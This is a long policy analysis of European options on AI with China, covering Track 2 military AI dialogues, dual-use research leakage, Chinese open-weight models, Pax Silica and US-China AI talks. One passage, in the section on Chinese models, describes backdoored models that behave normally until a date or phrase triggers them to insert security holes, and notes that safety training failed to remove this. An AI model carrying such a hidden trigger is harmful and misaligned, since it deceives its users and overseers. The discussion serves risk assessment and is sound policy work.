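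Chinese and European experts have a separate channel for discussing military AI. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation in Geneva, held four Track 2 meetings for them in 2024 and 2025. According to CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026), the participants worked through two scenarios. In one, a military decision-support system misidentifies a civilian ship, and the agencies and countries involved have no standard way of contacting each other. In the other, an AI-enabled weapon causes unintended harm on land, and it is unclear whether to blame the algorithm, the operators or their superiors.

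The participants recommended confidence-building measures in stages, starting with technical faults such as bias and unreliability, and faster exchange of information about incidents. They also wanted militaries to slow down AI-assisted decisions at critical moments so people have time to think. CISS and its partner propose regular meetings, with defence and foreign-policy officials as observers.

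The reported consensus is thin. Everyone agreed that the risks are urgent and that talks should continue, but people at such meetings usually agree on that. The ship scenario is more useful because it identifies a specific gap that two governments could close. Abram, who has taken part in some dialogues on military AI, says he saw real opportunities for agreement.

Europe could follow all this advice at once, because each proposal involves different people. Abram's needs regulators willing to learn from a censor. Seaman's needs engineers and companies, many of whom already sit on the same committees. The CISS dialogues need people generals listen to. Only Arcesati's proposal deals mainly with frontier models, and it comes closest to involving secrets about how to build them.

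### What joint work could leak

Some of what Chinese partners learn from working with Europeans could reach the People's Liberation Army (PLA) or the police. There is some evidence about this risk, because European scientists had worked with China on AI for years before anyone proposed safety talks.

*AI Entanglements* (Arcesati, Chang and colleagues, 2023), a MERICS study, counted 36,951 English-language AI papers from 2017 to 2022 with at least one author at an institution in mainland China or Hong Kong and one at an institution in the EU, Britain, Norway or Switzerland. The data came from OpenAlex, an open database of research. British institutions took part in about 47 percent of the papers and German ones in 12 percent. Between 2017 and 2021, papers with Chinese co-authors rose from about 5 to 10 percent of Europe's AI research, and from 11 to 21 percent of Britain's.

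Investment ties were much weaker. The researchers used Crunchbase, a commercial database, to count funding deals:

| Deals, 2017–2022 | Number | Share of all AI deals there | Money raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese investors in European AI companies | 98 | 1.2% | €1.4 billion |
| European investors in Chinese AI companies | 81 | 3.7% | €11.2 billion |

The sums include money from every investor in a deal, so they overstate what Chinese and European investors paid.

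The most alarming figure is that 16,386 of the papers, or 44 percent, had a co-author at a Chinese institution that the military controls or that has close ties to it. This figure classifies papers by partner, not by subject, and many of these universities also work on medicine or the environment. The researchers also searched for terms linked to surveillance, cybersecurity and military uses, and report "many" papers with such applications but give no total. Some examples are plainly bad. In 2022 a researcher at the German military's university in Munich co-wrote a paper with a PLA university on extracting data from satellite and aerial images, a step towards automated targeting. Working with a Chinese university that runs joint laboratories with the police ministry, a researcher in Huddersfield helped develop a way to detect "abnormal" behaviour on surveillance video.

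These figures end in 2022 and cover AI research in general, so they are weak evidence of how much a safety dialogue would leak. But the study also gives anyone planning such a dialogue a reason for concern. Tsinghua, which hosts CISS and whose address CnAISDA uses, also does important military AI research and trains PLA students in computer science. The study excludes Tsinghua from its risk assessment because so much of the university's work is civilian.

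Arcesati and colleagues conclude that Europe cannot stop all leakage without ending collaboration, and that China could read most of the published results anyway. They favor checking each partner and each likely use instead. This sometimes works, as when a mathematician who develops target-recognition algorithms was about to invite a Chinese expert on killer drones but dropped the plan after getting security advice. However, an export-control officer told the researchers that scientists at the officer's university routinely did "clearly dual-use" research with military-linked Chinese partners.

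Cooperation on safety research also risks leaking useful knowledge. Karson Elmgren gives several examples in RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), which Arcesati cites. Developers use human ratings to make a model follow the values they choose, and the same method works for the Party's values. Research into how models work internally has occasionally led to more efficient designs. Armies are also more likely to use a more reliable model. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, add that participants in a dialogue can unintentionally reveal what their own country's systems can do.

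How much sensitive information leaks depends on what the two sides do together. Suppose criminals are using a downloadable Chinese model to break into hospital software in Europe. Under an agreement on emergency contacts, the AI Office and a Chinese agency would already have named officials to call and agreed on what the first message should contain, such as the model, the kind of harm, and what the model's users should do. The Chinese agency could then ask the developer to look into the problem, and the Europeans would learn whether China had seen the same attacks. The main leak would be the news that some European hospitals are vulnerable, and the Europeans should leave out the details of the flaw until the hospitals have fixed it.

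If European and Chinese scientists tested the model together, they would learn far more, including how good it is at hacking, which safeguards fail, and whether a repair works. But they would need realistic hacking tasks and prompts that get past the safeguards. Elmgren points out that developers can use a test of hacking ability to train a model to hack. Both teams would leave with better tools for attack. If they also tested an American model, the Europeans would be revealing its weaknesses to China.

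One compromise is to share the testing method but keep the tasks secret. The two sides would agree on how many attempts a model gets and what counts as failure, then write their own tasks, test at home and exchange the results. This is probably what Arcesati means by "frameworks" for testing, since the same paper warns that cooperation on testing itself could hand over dual-use technology. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* They compared four areas of technical safety research and judged shared protocols and verification the most suitable for rivals. Shared protocols need verification because a country that receives only the results has to trust them unless it can check them.

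The leakage objection therefore seems strong against joint tests of dangerous abilities and fairly weak against most of Arcesati's list. It also matters less for Europe than for the United States in one respect. Elmgren worries that cooperation might shorten the American lead, even a few months of which could be valuable, but Europe has no such lead over China.

### Whether the talks would achieve anything

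Low-risk talks may also achieve little. Arcesati concedes that expert exchanges rarely influence policy, because governments hesitate to act on scientific advice. She calls for political backing to help change this, but supportive statements from EU politicians would not make Beijing or Washington accept limits on their laboratories.

The better reply is that contacts take years to produce results. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Elmgren argues in his RAND article that earlier contact between experts helped make this possible, and that the lack of it hindered similar help for China and Pakistan. A few historical cases cannot prove the point, and the Pakistani one is mixed evidence, because American officials also feared that better locks would encourage Pakistan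 to keep its weapons closer to launch.

Another objection, which Arcesati accepts, is that Beijing controls the Chinese participants. CISS does commissioned research for the foreign ministry, among others, so Europeans cannot assume that its experts speak only for themselves. Experts with official connections can carry a message to the ministry and bring back an answer, which is much of the point of Track 2, but they are less useful as independent witnesses to what the leadership really fears. Europeans can rely less on them by testing Chinese models themselves, as Arcesati recommends.

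American rules also narrow the choice of partners. The United States has put the Beijing Academy of AI, a leading laboratory, on its Entity List of restricted organisations. Arcesati thinks this may deter Europeans who would otherwise work with it.

Europe would also need someone to speak for it. The AI Office seemed too weak for the job when Arcesati wrote in December 2025, and she cited a report from that September on its trouble hiring staff. Its legal position has since become stronger. The Office supervises providers of general-purpose models, and under the AI Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to fine them in August 2026. Chinese developers with European customers now have more reason to answer the Office's questions. But enforcement also gives its staff more to do, and unless hiring has caught up, talks with China will compete with that work. A very small staff could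 keep an emergency contact list, but running joint tests safely would require specialists who can judge what they are giving away, and the Office has found them the hardest to recruit.

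## The case for keeping a distance, and how closely to follow Washington

European analysts who want more distance from China worry mainly about dependence. They argue that Europe has little to bargain with while it needs Chinese magnets and American chips, so it should build up its own strength before looking for common ground with Beijing.

### Strength first

Oertel (2025) makes this argument most fully in *Fighting Spirit*, a paper she wrote for a research programme at Oxford. She says Europeans can either settle for a comfortable place in an economic order that China dominates, which she calls fatalism, or embrace "full-scale competition" and try to win.

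She thinks Beijing has stopped taking Europe seriously. In a 2023 ECFR poll, two-thirds of Chinese respondents expected the EU to fall apart within twenty years. China has kept supporting Russia and exporting subsidised goods in large volumes, with few consequences despite European protests. It therefore has no obvious reason to make concessions on AI or anything else.

But Oertel also thinks Europe is stronger than Europeans believe. The EU's economy, at $19.4 trillion, is slightly larger than China's, and outside estimates put Chinese growth in 2024 at about 2 percent, well below the official 5 percent. China also needs European customers. In the first half of 2025, its exports to the United States fell by more than 20 percent while those to Europe rose by roughly 10 percent, so a credible threat to restrict access to the European market would hurt China.

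AI appears in the paper mostly as something Europe might buy. In the fatalist future, hospitals choose Chinese diagnostic tools, cities choose Chinese management software, and companies keep their data with Alibaba. Each purchase makes sense on its own, especially to buyers who distrust American suppliers as much as Chinese ones, but together they turn Europe into "a rule taker, a norm follower, and a technology consumer".

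To prevent this, Oertel would restrict exports of advanced technology, scrutinize research with Chinese partners more closely, and shut Chinese companies out of sectors such as grid equipment, electric cars and telecoms. She would require AI-powered products to meet strict cybersecurity rules. She would also remove the EU's internal trade barriers, which Mario Draghi estimates are equivalent to a 64 percent tariff on industrial equipment. She sees all this as more urgent because of Russia. Chinese and Russian arms makers work closely together, so technology that leaks to China could strengthen the Russian army fighting in Europe.

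CER's *China and Europe*, a policy brief from late 2025, finds that European governments call China a rival but don't act on it. It calls their strategies vague about ends and "even vaguer about means". The EU was already complaining about its trade deficit with China in 2007, and the deficit has more than doubled since. The EU has also funded at least 14 projects that brought European institutions together with researchers from the "Seven Sons", a group of Chinese universities with close military ties. Most dealt with decarbonisation, but some covered subjects such as advanced electronics.

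CER also reports that Europeans, who used to worry that China would steal their technology, now also have to worry that it will withhold its own. An Australian index of high-impact research in 64 critical technologies ranks China first in 56 and the EU first in two. Oertel's programme is therefore riskier than it sounds. Beijing could respond to the exclusion of its companies by cutting off rare-earth magnets, 98 percent of which the EU imported from China, according to a 2021 report.

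The argument for building strength first is convincing where Europe wants Beijing to give up money or power, for example by cutting subsidies or accepting limits on Chinese laboratories. It is a much weaker reason to put off an emergency contact list, because both sides gain from one and neither has to be forced. Europe could also wait a long time. Oertel wrote that Europe would be more likely to choose competition if relations between the United States and China got worse and Washington settled on a clear China policy, but Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and got on rather well.

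### Small models and industrial AI

Europe would also have to decide what kind of AI to be strong in. ECFR's *Deep pockets, DeepSeek, and the EU's digital drift*, an early 2025 commentary by a visiting fellow, advises the EU to stop trying to catch up on hardware. It recommends smaller models for particular industries, such as energy, pharmaceuticals and advanced manufacturing, where European companies are already strong and have useful data. Such models need less computing power and can often run on older chips.

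*Challenging US dominance* (Bômont and Rühlig, EUISS, 2025) draws a similar lesson from DeepSeek, which made up for scarce chips with efficiency. It did this partly through a design called mixture of experts, in which a router inside the model sends each piece of text to a few specialised sub-networks and leaves the rest idle, saving a lot of computation. Bômont and Rühlig think the EU's AI plans pay too little attention to such savings. They also caution against seeing DeepSeek as proof of Chinese independence, since it used Nvidia chips and built on Meta's published research.

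Bômont and Rühlig advise supporting models that are "good enough" for a given job, such as monitoring machinery or transcribing speech. Many companies put off using AI because a better model usually appears before their application is ready. They expect this problem to fade as adequate models become available for more tasks. That is plausible for transcription, where models can only get so much better. But in engineering or drug research, a company could keep losing ground for years to competitors with stronger general models.

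Neither piece argues for using Chinese models. But the usual cheap way to make a specialised model is to train an open-weight one further, and many of the most popular open-weight models are Chinese.

### Whether to use Chinese models

In January 2026 The Economist urged Europe to be pragmatic about Chinese AI models, arguing that they are nearly as good as American ones, much cheaper, and offer some insurance if the Trump administration restricts European access to American AI. Küsters, in *European AI Sovereignty Instead of Chinese Models*, accepts that openness is right for Europe but thinks The Economist has picked the wrong partner. He points out that a crisis over Taiwan could make Chinese suppliers just as unreliable as American ones.

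This reply applies more strongly to Chinese online services than to downloaded models. Once a company has a copy of the weights, neither Beijing nor Washington can take it back. The company would lose future versions, which matters in such a fast-moving field, but its existing software would keep running.

Küsters has a stronger argument about backdoors. A developer can train a model to behave normally until it meets a trigger, such as a date or a phrase, and then do something harmful. A coding model might write sound software for years, then start leaving security holes when a crisis begins. Küsters cites research in which safety training failed to remove such behaviour and models with a backdoor often did better than others on ordinary tasks, so good performance doesn't show that a model is safe. The research shows that a developer could plant a backdoor, but Küsters offers no evidence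 that a Chinese developer has done so.

He has more evidence on political bias. One analysis he cites found that DeepSeek censored politically sensitive topics in 85 percent of cases. Another found more Chinese propaganda in R1's answers than in ChatGPT's, even on culture and lifestyle. A third found that what bilingual models wrote about China was closer to the Party line in Chinese and more critical in English. That last result is mildly reassuring for most Europeans, since they don't write their prompts in Chinese.

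How much of this matters depends on where the model runs and what it does. Suppose a German machine maker wants a chatbot to answer mechanics' questions from its repair manuals. If the staff use DeepSeek's own app, their questions may end up on servers in China, where the law requires companies to cooperate with the security services. If the company downloads the model and runs it on its own computers without an outside connection, the questions stay on those computers and DeepSeek's online filters don't apply.

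The company still gets everything the developer trained into the model. Bômont and Rühlig write that the censorship affects only the online version, though they expect the model itself to reflect the authoritarian country it comes from. The censorship probably isn't limited to the online version, because a developer can also train a model to avoid a subject, and the downloaded copy will then avoid it too. Mechanics won't care what their chatbot says about Taiwan, but a school or a newspaper would. Further training can reduce the bias, although it's hard to be sure that none is left.

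Running the model locally doesn't remove a backdoor either, and testers can't easily search for a trigger they don't know. The machine maker can limit the damage by keeping the chatbot disconnected from the internet and the machines' controls. But if it uses a Chinese model to write the software in its products, it has no such protection unless someone checks the code. Weak safeguards also come with the download, so a model that can easily be persuaded to help a hacker still can be when it runs locally.

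Küsters's warning therefore seems right for power grids and software development but too broad for repair manuals. He would answer that Europe doesn't need to take even the small risk, because the French company Mistral and others already offer open models that are good enough for most industrial work. If so, Europe loses very little by avoiding Chinese models, and The Economist's case mostly fails. But he gives no test results comparing the European models with the Chinese ones, and the dispute depends heavily on that comparison.

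### Joining Pax Silica

If Europe keeps its distance from Chinese technology, it will, for now, rely more on American technology. Washington has encouraged this through Pax Silica, its supply-chain framework. According to Startmag's *All about Pax Silica*, Jacob Helberg, the American official who designed the framework, contrasts its "innovation sovereignty" with the "digital sovereignty" popular at the UN, and he thinks the latter leads to "synchronized mediocrity".

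At first the EU stayed out of the American project. Sweden and Greece had joined by April 2026, while the Netherlands hesitated over a project that bypassed Brussels. *Pax Silica*, which the Elcano Royal Institute in Madrid wrote before the EU joined, suggests that Washington preferred to deal with European countries separately because a divided Europe is easier to manage. The Netherlands mattered most because the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips.

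France objected loudly and reportedly called Pax Silica an attempt to "colonize Europe". Tao (2026) quotes the phrase from a Euronews report in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*, an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times, which had an interest in repeating it. The Commission signed for the whole EU anyway. In its 25 June notice, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), it presented the decision as good for supply chains and for Europe's own "tech sovereignty". Member states were joining one by one, so it probably also wanted to avoid being the only one left outside.

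The declaration isn't legally binding, so signing it didn't commit the EU to copying American export controls. Still, an Italian think-tank paper summarised in Startmag's *What is Pax Silica* describes membership as a long-term choice that pushes countries away from Beijing. The benefits for members are unclear. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* notes that foreign companies appear unable to join the supplier groups in a related American programme for exporting AI. If so, Europeans could buy from those groups but not sell through them.

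By November Washington wanted to turn Pax Silica into a wider economic security pact, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). Members were due to endorse the plan in San Francisco on 15 November. France's early objection had become fairly common, and EU countries complained about vague definitions, the American use of the word "superintelligence", and the risk to their freedom to regulate.

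### Why coordination with Washington is hard

MERICS had hoped for something more equal. In *Staying focused* (February 2025), Bartsch, Fix and colleagues cut an earlier list of seven priorities for transatlantic China policy to the three they thought could survive a second Trump term. They wanted Europe to take over more of its own defence, and Europe and the United States to act jointly against Chinese overproduction and coordinate technology controls better. They dropped working with China on climate change, and neither list included AI safety talks.

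In their chapter on technology controls, Arcesati and her colleague Antonia Hmaidi explain that Europe has less choice about following Washington than its debates suggest. Under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, the United States can demand a licence for a product made abroad by a foreign company if it contains American technology or was made with it. Nearly all advanced products meet one of these conditions. Arcesati and Hmaidi ask Washington to say which controls protect security and which protect American business, and they ask Europe to write its own export strategy. Otherwise, they warn, resentment of the United States could push Europeans towards more technology cooperation with China.

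*Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (Calcara and Meyers, 2026), published fourteen months later by the Brussels think tank CERRE, found that the problem had got worse. It names three barriers: American policy is unpredictable, EU countries disagree about whether China is a threat, and Washington treats its allies mostly as customers.

A European government that had followed Washington's policy on technology exports to China would have changed course four or five times between April and December 2025. In April the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China, and by July it had allowed the sales again, reportedly in return for 15 percent of the proceeds. In September it extended its export controls to subsidiaries of restricted companies. China responded with limits on rare earths that also hit European factories, and both governments suspended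 their measures after Trump and Xi met in October. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, which is roughly six times as powerful as the H20, for a 25 percent fee.

Europeans also suspect that the controls favour American companies. Calcara and Meyers report that some American chip equipment makers regularly received licences to sell to China while the Dutch government restricted ASML's sales there. The Americans can reply that the share of ASML's revenue coming from China was rising at the time.

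Calcara and Meyers don't think a grand agreement on AI is possible for now. They recommend regular talks to avoid surprises, joint planning for Chinese retaliation, and cooperation on older types of chip, where European and American interests are closer. They also think Europe has more leverage than it uses, since American chipmakers depend on ASML's machines and on Belgian research. Their position is close to that of Oertel, who wants "pragmatic collaboration" with the United States and "no illusions" about where it is heading.

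### Washington starts talking to Beijing

The Biden administration's AI talks with Beijing didn't last, and Trump did not revive them in his first year back in office. Europeans who wanted to stay close to Washington therefore had a reason to avoid such talks too, until Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to resume them.

At the White House in late September, the two leaders set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) call the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in the American text and the "AI Dialogue" in the Chinese one. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for all AI, including today's chatbots. EU countries objected to this usage in Pax Silica, and in an agreement it could cause confusion about which systems the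 rules cover.

On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China would share methods for testing advanced models before they are released, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump was less keen. In September he had said he was reluctant to add guardrails that might cause the United States to lose its lead, according to ChinaTechNews.com's longer version of the story.

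Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. The principle is welcome but hard to check, because neither army will let the other inspect its targeting software. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) adds that the two sides will draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", though the dialogue has mostly produced promises so far.

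The rivalry between Washington and Beijing continued even as relations improved. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug at a summit that left disputes over chips and export controls unresolved. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports new American limits on AI chips, which analysts saw as a test of the improved relations.

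The US-China dialogue means Europeans can no longer cite loyalty to Washington as a reason not to talk to Beijing. The Trump administration is not soft on China, and the incident channel and exchange of testing methods are close to what Arcesati proposed for Europe in 2025. The dialogue also shows that a government can tighten chip controls and discuss safety in the same month.

Supporters of strength first can argue instead that Washington got its dialogue because it has the leading laboratories and the chips China wants, and that Europe has neither. They could add that a European channel is now unnecessary, since Washington could pass on any warning. But Europe would then be relying on an administration that, according to Calcara and Meyers, gives little weight to its allies' interests. Many incidents would also concern Europe alone, such as a flaw in a Chinese model that European hospitals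 use and American ones don't. Calcara and Meyers report that Europeans already fear Washington will trade away export controls in a deal with Beijing. Washington could also trade away safety rules, and Europe would hear about it afterwards.

### Talks that support a firmer policy

Stec's *Resilient engagement playbook* offers a way to talk to Beijing without giving up the tougher policy that Oertel and CER want. He thinks Europe should use talks mainly to manage crises and limit damage, because deeper cooperation is often out of reach. Contact helped when China restricted rare earths in 2025, and it can help after an incident such as the alleged laser targeting of a German aircraft by a Chinese warship. Stec counts AI regulation among the global problems on which Europe can't ignore China.

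He also sees risks in such talks. Beijing has used upcoming visits to get European governments to postpone measures it dislikes, and it tends to publicize its own version of what the two sides agreed. Stec therefore wants governments to announce the purpose of a meeting beforehand, coordinate with the rest of the EU, and go ahead with any planned restrictions regardless of the talks. The purpose can be as modest as warning Beijing off or finding out how it would react to something.

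Where the two sides do agree to cooperate, he asks for deadlines, results that outsiders can verify, and clauses that let Europe suspend its part if China doesn't deliver. Vague agreements have disappointed before. Italy joined the Belt and Road Initiative through a loosely worded memorandum and chose not to renew it in 2023 after seeing little benefit. Even a precise agreement can disappoint if it is hard to enforce. In 2021 the EU and China promised to protect 100 of each other's regional foods and drinks from imitation, but Chinese law still makes it difficult to bring cases to court.

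An emergency contact list for AI would suit these conditions well. The two sides could exchange names by a fixed date and make a test call every few months, so everyone would know whether the Chinese side had answered. If it hadn't, Europe could drop the arrangement and lose almost nothing. Joint research is a worse fit, because Europe could suspend future meetings but couldn't take back what the scientists had already shared.
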